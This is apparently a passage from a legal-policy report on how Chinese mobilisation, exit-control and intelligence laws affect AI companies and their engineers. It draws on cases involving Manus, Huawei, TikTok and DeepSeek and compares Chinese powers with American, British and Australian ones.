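Once a mobilisation begins, a company with military tasks must organise its research and production to meet military contracts and deliver on time. Article 49 also requires government departments to arrange for other organisations to support that company with technology and staff. This is the clearest way a civilian AI company could be required to lend its engineers to a defence contractor. The state compensates companies that suffer direct economic losses from military research and production tasks.

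The law also lets the state take property. The draft's chapter on civilian resources covered only requisition, which is temporary use followed by return. The adopted chapter's title adds expropriation. The draft defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which clearly includes a data centre. Model weights may not be covered, since they are not goods in the ordinary sense, but an agency that controlled the data centre would often have the weights too.

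Individual engineers have a duty to perform national defence service, which means supporting combat operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. The April draft applies this duty to men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, and removes the age limits for people with special expertise who are needed for particular tasks. It exempts schoolteachers in compulsory education, people too ill to serve, and pregnant or nursing women, among others. It has no exemption for conscientious objectors, although county governments may exempt additional people.

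The draft's list of industries that must provide defence service includes telecommunications, cybersecurity and defence research, and the adopted Article 60 keeps them, according to Datenna's summary. The list does not name AI, but it could still cover a company that sells cloud services or security software as well as AI models.

An engineer who refuses defence service first receives an order to comply by a deadline. If the engineer misses it, the county government can compel them to do the work. The draft's article on citizens sets no fine, but another article still allows police penalties and criminal prosecution. It is hard to see how officials could physically force someone to write good code, so in practice they would probably rely on the threat of those penalties or find another engineer.

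Resigning might no longer help once an area is mobilised. The draft allows the authorities there to restrict people's movements and impose "special work systems" in companies. It does not specify whether such a system could override the right to leave on 30 days' notice. If the mobilisation disrupts arbitration or the courts, the rules on suspending cases also apply, so an engineer could wait a long time for a ruling. According to Datenna, the final law requires special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely. An engineer could cite that requirement but would have no quick way to enforce it.

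Chinese officials reject the idea that the revision prepares the country for a long war. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said on 24 September that China's mobilisation policy is defensive and that others should not read too much into it, the Beijing News reported. His assurance concerns when China would use the law and does not narrow the duties of a company or an engineer once a mobilisation has begun.

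Article 11 of the law also forbids every organisation and individual to leak state secrets, work secrets or trade secrets that they learn through mobilisation work. Unlike the State Secrets Law's article on work secrets, it binds ordinary companies and their staff, and it already applies in peacetime. Suppose an engineer learns during a mobilisation drill that an open model for directing supply trucks fails whenever its satellite data are a few minutes old. The engineer can tell the people running the drill, but warning a foreign researcher who uses the same model could break Article 11, even if nobody has classified the drill.

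## Travel limits on AI staff in 2025 and 2026

Some leading AI staff at private Chinese companies reportedly now need official approval to travel abroad, even if they have never held a classified post. An engineer who resigns to avoid military work may therefore be unable to take a job in another country. Outsiders know about this approval system only from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. By contrast, a published State Council regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, lets ministries stop people who have broken technology export rules from leaving China (an exit ban).

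### From nuclear scientists to private AI staff

For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. State-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports. The State Secrets Law requires people in classified posts to get approval before travelling abroad. Private AI companies were mostly outside this system, although some of their engineers had to tell the authorities about foreign trips in advance.

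In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had gone further and begun to require approval for foreign travel by people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials had told some startup founders, researchers and executives that the requirement applied to them. They chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer, so an engineer probably could not escape the requirement by changing jobs. Bloomberg's sources did not know how far down the hierarchy it would reach.

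In *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, Ghosh (2026) wrote for Reuters that the news agency could not immediately verify the report. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

The evidence about passports at DeepSeek is weaker. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarises the same Bloomberg report. It adds that top researchers at private companies must surrender their passports to their employers, and that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in 2026. Bloomberg's text mentions passports being held only at state-owned companies. Other press claims about passports at DeepSeek go back to early 2025 and remain unconfirmed.

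On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the report said that the measure is not a complete ban on travel and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. According to a Ukrainian summary, two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips, and officials plan to add more people over time. The September report is consistent with the one from May but does not independently confirm it, because Bloomberg published both.

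### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The company started in Beijing in 2022 and moved to Singapore in 2025, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Less than a year later, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion.

In March 2026 the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated Meta's purchase of the company, the Financial Times reported. In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the deal. The authorities also began investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

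The state formally ordered the sale unwound, but the exit bans are known only from press reports, which do not give their legal basis. The bans came six months before the new exit regulation took effect, so the authorities must have used an older power or acted informally. Moving the company to Singapore did not protect founders who were in China.

New State Council rules on investment abroad, published on 1 June 2026 and in force a month later, have since made such moves harder. According to Morrison Foerster, sending technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training can count as exporting technology under the rules. A Chinese AI company that transfers its research team to a Singapore office may therefore need a licence for what the team knows, even if it sends no files.

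### Who can be stopped from leaving

Article 3 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) protects citizens' lawful right to leave and enter the country, but Article 12 lists exceptions. One allows State Council departments to stop a citizen who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, and another allows administrative regulations to add grounds.

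The State Council used that second power in 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed the new 19-article regulation on 22 July and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), dealt mainly with safety warnings for travellers and did not mention technology. The new grounds for exit bans are in Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English.

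Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law also covers exit bans. The first three rows of the table come from the new regulation, and the last two come from Article 33.

| Who can be stopped | Who decides | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A citizen detained for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
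| A citizen whose illegal acts abroad endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or other body verifies the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| A citizen who broke export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed period |
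| A citizen who might endanger national security, or seriously damage national interests, after leaving | Ministry of State Security | "A certain period" |
| A person suspected of espionage | State security organs at provincial level or above | No fixed period |

Lawyers and analysts disagree about when officials can use the technology ground to impose an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, think it requires an actual violation, so officials could not stop an engineer from leaving merely for working in AI or for a particular company. CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for banning anyone who may threaten national security from leaving, even if they have broken no specific law.

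Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, because the new technology ground applies to a citizen who "violates" the rules. But Article 4 does not require a court or regulator to establish the violation first, and the phrase "or other regulations" leaves the list of rules open. CISTEC's description is accurate for the older exception in Article 12 of the 2012 law and for the Ministry of State Security's power under Article 33, which both depend on what officials think a person might do. An engineer who has broken no rule can therefore still face an exit ban, though not on the new technology ground.

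Officials explained the change by pointing to people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology, according to a translated interview published by Zhitongcaijing (2026). This concern about future conduct suggests that ministries will want to restrict travel on technology grounds early, perhaps with little evidence of a violation.

Whether an engineer has violated the rules depends partly on what counts as exporting technology. The regulation on technology trade, in the Chinese text that JETRO hosts, covers transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including transfers of technical secrets and technical services. It permits these exports unless another law or regulation restricts them. An engineer on holiday in Japan transfers nothing, but one who joins a foreign laboratory and rebuilds a former employer's secret training method might well do so,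 and would break the rules if that method is restricted. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access or a laptop could also transfer controlled technology.

### Notice and appeal

Under Article 6 of the regulation, the authority that imposes an exit ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to contest it. The authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Border officers then tell the person only what the deciding authority has told them to pass on.

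The exception could easily cover most bans on AI staff, because the National Security Law treats technology as part of national security. A lawyer might argue that a threat to "industrial or technological security" is not automatically a threat to national security, since the regulation uses different terms for the two, but the law's broad definition makes that argument weak.

The usual ways to contest a ban are to apply for reconsideration by the ministry that imposed it or to file an administrative suit, which has the same limits on evidence as other security cases. An engineer without written notice may not even know which ministry to sue.

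### Does the approval system have a legal basis?

The new regulation does not require AI staff to ask permission before each trip, and Song and Guan state that it does not create a new approval regime. The 2012 law and Article 33 allow officials to stop particular people from travelling, but they do not impose a standing duty to seek approval. The State Secrets Law imposes that duty only on people in classified posts. Unless the authorities have quietly put the affected staff in that category, the approval requirement Bloomberg describes appears to be an informal instruction.

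Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's travel approval and custody of passports from a formal exit ban. An official who travels without the employer's permission has broken an internal rule, but border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has imposed one and notified them. The same should be true of a private engineer who ignores an instruction to seek approval. But officials can impose a formal ban as soon as they learn of the trip, and the engineer may only find out at the airport.

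An engineer has clearer legal grounds to object if the company holds their passport. Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law forbids employers from keeping a worker's identity card or other documents, and the labour authorities can order employers to return them. A complaint would still be risky if the company were acting on instructions from a security agency.

The reported rule on families has the weakest legal basis. Article 4 applies to the person who committed the violation and does not mention relatives. The Ministry of State Security could use Article 33 to stop an executive's spouse, such as a primary school teacher, from going abroad only if it concluded that the spouse's own trip might harm the country. It is hard to see how it could reach that conclusion about a child. The rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that the executive returns.

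### The July 2026 talks on access to models

On 8 July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had held meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, the start-up Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The discussions covered both closed models and those that anyone can download. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

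The Straits Times, which carried the report, also quotes one source as saying officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The ministry could not create this offence alone, because only a statute can create a crime. A new offence may not be necessary, because the Criminal Law already punishes people who supply trade secrets to foreign recipients. It would matter most if it also covered leaks inside China or information that does not qualify as a trade secret.

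Chinese legal experts discussed possible limits on AI models in May. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would undergo a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal is not law.

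The exit regulation came out three weeks after the Reuters report and addresses part of the same concern by making technology violations a ground for an exit ban. It does not restrict access to models or create an offence.

If China did adopt such limits, safety disclosures would become riskier. An engineer who describes problems in a downloadable model now is sharing information that foreign researchers could find for themselves. If the company could release the model only in China, the same description would give foreigners information they could not otherwise get, and an official could more easily call it an illegal transfer of technology.

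### Leaving to avoid certain work

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company resigns rather than adapt a model for military drones, and has a job offer from a laboratory in Toronto. The engineer has no classified post. If no official has ever contacted them about travel, they can probably leave China like anyone else. They should not take company files with them, and they should check whether the new job would involve restricted technology.

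Article 3 of the exit regulation also requires people to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave. Immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons, and the laboratory is responsible for the accuracy of its invitation letter. An engineer who describes the move as a holiday gives officers a separate ground for refusing permission to leave.

The outlook is much worse if officials have already told the engineer to seek approval. Resigning would not cancel that instruction, because it seems to be based on the engineer's skills. The engineer can apply and explain the new job, but officials may refuse orally or not reply, which would leave the engineer with little to show a court. Asking for a written decision is reasonable, though it might prompt a formal ban.

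Whether an engineer can leave China therefore depends more on timing than on legal argument. Bloomberg noted that the controls may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials regard them as important. A junior engineer who expects to object to military work has a better chance of leaving than the head of a research team. Senior staff who cannot leave the country can at least get out of the work by resigning.

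### Speaking from abroad

An exit ban cannot affect a Chinese engineer who is abroad until they return. The regulation then allows a ban of up to three years for illegal acts abroad that endangered national security and interests. The regulation also applies to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, as the Russian site CNews notes about the technology-related ground for exit bans.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that officials can impose this ban without charges, a defence or a court verdict. It fears that giving an interview or attending a rally could be enough, depending on what an embassy reports. This reading is fair, except that the act must be illegal as well as harmful to national security, so a critical interview that breaks no Chinese law should not count. But the same officials decide whether the act was illegal, and the security laws are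 vague enough that they can easily decide it was.

HRIC also warns that officials decide on the ban after people return, so people will learn of it only once they have crossed the border. Article 4 specifies when the ban starts but not when officials may decide to impose it. Either way, the engineer may get no warning before booking a flight home.

The legal risk to an engineer who raises a safety concern from London depends mostly on what the engineer says, as it does inside China. Describing unpublished results from a former employer's model could lead to a ban under the technology ground, which has no fixed limit, and possibly to a criminal case on the engineer's return.

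Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily acquires another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. The exit bans in Article 4 then no longer apply to that person, although CISTEC points out that China can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case. Relatives in China can still face travel restrictions, and an engineer whose spouse and children need permission to travel may have to choose between speaking openly and seeing them.

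## Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek: how foreign analysts and governments read the laws

When foreign governments restrict Chinese technology companies, they often cite the companies' legal duties to assist the Chinese state. This argument became prominent in the dispute over Huawei, the world's largest producer of equipment for 5G mobile networks, and governments later applied it to the video app TikTok and to DeepSeek. Lawyers disagree about what the statutes allow, and many critics think the wording matters less than the Party's power over companies.

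### Huawei's legal opinion

In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, was considering a ban on using public subsidies to buy from suppliers that threatened national security. Huawei responded that May with a 37-page opinion by two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a well-known Chinese law firm. The Financial Times picked out four of its claims:

- No law empowers the authorities to order a backdoor, a hidden route into a network, so Huawei has no duty to build one.
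- Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests when intelligence officers ask for help.
- The National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- The laws on terrorism and espionage are explicit about their scope, so officials can demand help only for clear and specific purposes.

The claim about backdoors has the most support in the text, because no Chinese security statute uses the word. But Lester Ross, the Beijing lawyer who had doubts about the spying law, called the argument "disingenuous" because it left out the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Article 18 of the 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law also requires something close to what Zhong Lun denied. Telecoms operators and internet service providers must give the police and the state security organs "technical interfaces" and help with decryption in terrorism cases. Huawei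 could reply that it sells equipment and that the duty falls on the operators who run it, but that reply would not cover its own cloud services.

Zhong Lun told the newspaper that the National Intelligence Law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. This safeguard is weak because Article 40 of the constitution, which protects private correspondence, makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations, and because Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. Wang Congwei, a partner at another Beijing firm, thought Huawei could not refuse to hand over data stored in China.

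The claim about foreign subsidiaries was also disputed. In a 2019 memorandum, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling read the National Intelligence Law literally and concluded that it might cover every company in a Chinese group, including those abroad. The memorandum shows what an official could argue from the wording, but it did not assess how Chinese agencies apply the law. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told the Financial Times that territory was a "red herring" because anyone who refused the state would face consequences whatever the law provided.

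Huawei also asked Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance thought the opinion provided "a sound analysis" but said the London firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis, which obtained the review, found an explicit warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's Polish office still included it among "independent legal opinions". The review is therefore poor evidence that a foreign firm independently confirmed Huawei's position.

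Sinopsis also questioned Zhong Lun's independence. One of the two lawyers belongs to the Communist Party, the firm's managing partner is also its deputy Party secretary, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. Party membership does not make a legal argument wrong, but a Chinese firm would have found it hard to publish an opinion that damaged one of the country's most important exporters. The opinion's conclusion in Huawei's favour is therefore weak evidence of what the law requires.

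Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, did not face those pressures, and his support is more useful to Huawei. The article *Huawei* quotes the blog of Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, who wrote that deLisle had submitted a separate statement that "largely" supported the company. Clarke disagreed with deLisle and hoped his own description of the statement was fair.

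Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania emphasised the laws' ambiguity in a Strategist article about Huawei. They quoted the company's assertion that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. Ambiguity favours the agency, because it decides first what the law means and the company has to object afterwards.

### Clarke's argument: power without a statute

Clarke published his rebuttal of Zhong Lun in March 2019. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he had also read Clifford Chance's review and said it generally agreed with Zhong Lun. He mainly argues that a party-state with so many ways to put pressure on a company can make it comply without any statute, so Huawei's customers would still face the risk even if Zhong Lun had read every article correctly.

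The same reasoning limits what critics can prove with Article 7. If the state never needed the National Intelligence Law to compel a company, the law's existence is not evidence that the state has done so, and repealing it would not make Huawei safe. In 2012, five years before the law passed, the US House intelligence committee had already concluded that Huawei and its competitor ZTE would have to cooperate with any Chinese government request to use their systems for malicious purposes. The committee found a potential for harm but did not establish that either company had breached national security.

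Sinopsis suggests that officials cite the statute anyway because quoting a Chinese law in a public document is easier than explaining the country's political system or revealing classified information about real incidents. A government that cites Article 7 may have evidence it cannot publish, or it may have none, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Robert Williams of Yale Law School took a similar view to Clarke's in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (2020), calling it "inconceivable" that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request for data or intelligence help on a national security matter. He argued that the political system gives a company that sincerely wants to be independent no credible way to prove that it is. But he also thought that American politicians exaggerated the Party's control, and he quoted Meg Rithmire, a political scientist who disputes the idea that everything a Chinese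 company does follows a plan made in Beijing.

Clarke's argument is convincing on whether the state can compel a company, but it does not help estimate how often the state does so, or distinguish a company that handles military communications from one that makes a photo filter. A foreign buyer still needs to know where the data are stored, which staff can access them and whether outsiders can inspect the software.

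The statutes also matter more to individuals than Clarke's argument might suggest. A local officer who wants an engineer's help has less power than the Party leadership, and may need a superior's approval, prefer to avoid a complaint, or give up when a company lawyer asks for the legal basis. Penalties also depend on the text, so an engineer who declines to export a file can better judge the risk by knowing that the Data Security Law provides for a fine.

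### The Party's levers inside and outside companies

Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies and requires each company to support their activities. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with at least three full Party members should form one. Almost every large AI company therefore has, or should have, a Party organisation.

The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, but in a private company the Party constitution gives the Party organisation the tasks of implementing Party policy, overseeing compliance with the law and promoting the company's healthy development. The organisation has no formal right to overrule a private company's board. Its influence probably depends on who belongs to it, since a Party secretary who is also a vice-president can give instructions as a manager. The 2012 House inquiry complained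 that Huawei would not properly explain what its Party committee did.

An engineer may never learn that a task began with the Party organisation, since a manager can assign it as ordinary work. Engineers who are Party members must also obey Party decisions, and the Party can discipline or expel those who refuse. Expulsion could end a career in a state laboratory, although it is not a legal penalty.

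Regulators can put pressure on companies. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to close a popular joke app in China. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen Party work in the company and said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. TikTok has said the investment concerns only ByteDance's services in China.

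The ride-hailing company Didi came under much heavier pressure. It listed its shares in New York in the summer of 2021, and within days the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws, 16,000 times the maximum fine for refusing data to the police. The industry ministry's suspension of Alibaba after Log4j was a far milder penalty. A manager who receives a quiet request from a state security bureau will remember cases like these, even though other agencies handled them.

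Williams cites a study for a US congressional commission which found that private companies may volunteer data in the hope of favourable policies or investment. There would then be no government order to find.

Companies sometimes resist official requests. In 2019, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly declined to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Williams notes that such examples come from outside national security, and could not imagine a Chinese company openly defying investigators in a security case. Still, the examples show that managers weigh requests rather than automatically obeying every one.

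### The US Supreme Court and TikTok

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or stop operating it. The law followed two years of talks on a security agreement that US officials had decided would not reduce the risk enough. TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech.

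The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law unanimously. The justices wrote that Chinese laws require ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work and to ensure that the government can access private data the company holds. They cited a US House committee report and did not name any Chinese statute, although the language about intelligence work closely resembles Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law.

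The description of Chinese law supported the government's argument that China could obtain sensitive information about TikTok's more than 170 million American users through ByteDance. The appeals court had also considered the danger that China would secretly manipulate what users saw. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, that court ruled that the government met a demanding test for laws that restrict speech. The Supreme Court relied on the data argument and applied a less demanding test, under which the law had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

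The Supreme Court accepted that China might not yet have used ByteDance to obtain American data, but held that Congress could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that it might. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) reports that the justices called the concerns "well-supported". In the appeals court, the government had acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States.

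The judgment is weak authority on Chinese law because the Court was deciding whether an American law violated the US Constitution. The justices did not hear full argument about Article 7 or explain when the duty to assist begins, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale.

### The Irish regulator and TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok under European Union privacy law because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2025, the commission fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop transferring European users' data to China unless it complied with that law within six months. Most of the fine, €485 million, was for unlawful transfers.

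The transfers happened mainly through remote access. Employees in China could open European data held on servers elsewhere, which European law treats as sending the data to China. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store European data on Chinese servers. In April 2025 it corrected this, telling the regulator it had discovered two months earlier that some of the data had been stored there.

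A company that uses standard contracts to export personal data from the EU must verify that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in Europe. TikTok's own assessment had found that Chinese laws on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence differed materially from European standards. The regulator concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed the protection Chinese law offered and so had not dealt with possible access by the Chinese authorities.

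This decision cited Chinese statutes far more specifically than the Supreme Court did, and it put the burden of proof on the company. TikTok announced that it would appeal and said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European user data or given them any. Even if true, that statement does not address the regulator's objection that TikTok could not show the data would be safe if a request came.

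European authorities applied this test to the United States before they applied it to China. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance laws did not give Europeans equivalent protection. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data there. Neither decision required proof that an American agency had read a particular user's messages. China can reasonably complain about some American measures that single out its companies, but that complaint is much weaker against the Irish decision on TikTok.

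### The American ban on DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already use. The order had already been in force for months. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates it to 26 June, while Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, dates it to July.

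The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek under an American law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main passages on China. The department states that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese legal system gives cyber and intelligence bodies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. It does not name a Chinese statute in the quoted passages.

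The department claimed that prompts from American officials could reach the Chinese government and produce useful intelligence. It wrote that using the apps "may" transfer sensitive data and that the data "could" be useful, but it did not allege that China had demanded any. Its sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional report and a security company's study of the iPhone app. It only needed to show a risk, because it was deciding what the government should buy.

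The argument from Chinese law supports applying the order to DeepSeek's own app, because an official who types a question there sends it to a server in China. The argument does not fit a DeepSeek model that an American contractor has downloaded and runs on its own computers. No prompts go to China in that case, so a Chinese officer using the Data Security Law could not get them from DeepSeek. The order still covers outside products built on DeepSeek's technology. For these, the department has to rely on its separate warning that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a technical claim that specialists can test.

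Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, they cannot do essential work without the product. The order does not apply to private companies or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, also because of its data collection and the risk of leaks.

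China objected on the day of publication. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory, accused the United States of using security as a cover for suppressing Chinese companies, and promised "all necessary measures" if the action substantively harmed China's interests.

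Mao's reported answer did not address the claim about Chinese law. A more persuasive reply would have explained which official must approve a demand for a foreign user's prompts and how DeepSeek could contest it. The complaint about overstretching also sounds odd from a government that defines national security to include "other major State interests".

### Is every citizen an agent?

Some commentators treat the legal duty as grounds for suspecting everyone it covers. The Cipher Brief article that called Article 7 an announcement of compelled theft argues that the only prudent response is to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors. Its examples include a Chinese-owned hotel that operated beside a Swiss military airbase until 2023. The owner insisted that the business had nothing to do with the airstrip, and the article asks how a Western government could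 know whether that was true.

This is a fair question about a hotel next to a base for advanced fighter aircraft, where the location would be a concern whoever owned the building. But a legal duty to help intelligence agencies on request is a poor basis for judging more than a billion people. The duty does not show that an agency has made a request, and intelligence services have no use for most people's help. A laboratory that excluded every Chinese applicant would lose many honest researchers and could still hire a spy of another nationality.

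Suspicion of Chinese citizens also harms those who want to refuse to assist the state. An engineer who leaves a Chinese company to avoid military work needs a foreign company to hire them. If foreign companies treat Chinese citizenship as proof of an intelligence link, the engineer has fewer ways to leave, and the Chinese authorities have less reason to fear losing skilled staff. Employers can reduce the security risk more precisely by restricting everyone's access to sensitive systems and asking about pressure on relatives.

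### Is Article 7 an automatic order?

A related mistake is to describe Article 7 as giving the state constant access to every Chinese company. The scholars who dispute whether the law permits offensive spying, including Tanner and Gu, still discuss help that an agency asks for. The Supreme Court's short description doesn't mention the request, which could make the duty look like a requirement to supply data continuously.

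Williams quotes Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese data policy, who thinks it is wrong to imagine that the government has unlimited real-time access to companies' data. Two events support this view. The industry ministry learned of the Log4j flaw from a third party, two weeks after an Alibaba engineer found it. In September 2026, officials reportedly had to visit DeepSeek and Moonshot and question staff to find out how much user data had gone abroad. This evidence is limited because neither agency is an intelligence service, but both would have benefited from an automatic feed of company data if one existed.

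Sacks adds that the government can get data when it wants them. That may be reason enough for a foreign company to choose another supplier. But how the government gets the data matters a lot to an engineer, because someone has to decide how to respond to a demand.

### How much does "in accordance with law" protect?

Huawei's defenders rely on phrases in the National Intelligence Law that restrict intelligence work to what is lawful. Zhong Lun argued that officers cannot compel a company to act against its lawful interests, and its spokesperson added that the intelligence service must respect human rights. Both statements reflect the law's text.

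The phrases would be a firm limit only if someone outside the agency could enforce them. A partner at a Chinese law firm told the Financial Times anonymously that China has no "litigation path" for a company that wants to resist such a demand. The other laws that define what is lawful are also broad, so an officer who cites the Counter-Terrorism Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law will usually have some lawful basis for requesting existing data.

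A company lawyer can still cite the wording to question a request without appearing disloyal, but this is unlikely to help once a senior official has decided the matter is important.

### What the lack of known cases means

Huawei's statement that no government had asked it to do intelligence work may be true, but Article 7 requires secrecy, so the company would have to say the same thing if it had been asked. There are no published precedents. A Zhong Lun spokesperson told the Financial Times that such cases are rare, which would explain the absence, but secrecy and a lack of courts to hear such disputes would explain it equally well.

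In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website notes on a government instruction about coverage of the Tiananmen anniversary. Yahoo's American ownership did not protect him, as the company had a business in China and gave the authorities information about his account. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad, and its judgment made the case public.

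The case long predates the National Intelligence Law, which supports Clarke's view that the state did not need Article 7. It also matters to an engineer who wants to warn someone abroad, because the company that carries the message may have to identify its sender, and the sender may learn of this only in court.

Shi's case justifies treating compelled access as a real possibility, especially for data about people the authorities want to find, but it does not show how common such demands are.

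### How American, British and Australian powers compare

Democracies also compel companies to help their security services in secret. The table compares the Chinese duty with one power from each of three countries.

| Power | What officials can require | Who approves | Secrecy | How the recipient can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national security letter | Basic customer and billing records, but not the content of messages | A senior FBI official | The FBI can forbid disclosure if it certifies a risk of harm | A federal court can review the demand and the secrecy order |
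| British technical capability notice | The ability to provide data, which can include removing the company's own encryption | A minister and a senior judge | No disclosure without permission | Ministerial review with legal and technical advice, and a specialist tribunal |
| Australian technical capability notice | A new technical capability, but no "systemic weakness" | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's agreement | Up to five years in prison for unauthorised disclosure | An outside assessment that includes a retired judge, and limited court review |
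| China's National Intelligence Law | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | Not specified for requests for help | A duty to keep intelligence work secret | A complaint to the authorities |

The British and Australian laws expressly allow the government to make a company build something new. Chinese law has no such clause, as Zhong Lun could point out. Zhou Hanhua, the Chinese scholar who compared Chinese and Australian law, therefore has some reason to object when Australians treat compelled assistance as peculiarly Chinese.

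The main difference is review by someone outside the executive, although this varies by country. A British judge must approve a notice before it takes effect, whereas in Australia a company has to object afterwards. American companies have repeatedly challenged their government's powers. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Williams found it difficult to imagine a Chinese company doing the same in a security case.

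Even with court review, a company may lose, and the public may not learn of the case for years. Yahoo secretly challenged an American surveillance order in 2007 and lost the following year, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The court papers did not come out until 2014. Microsoft won an appeal over emails stored in Dublin, but the Financial Times notes that the United States then passed a law requiring companies to hand over data held overseas.

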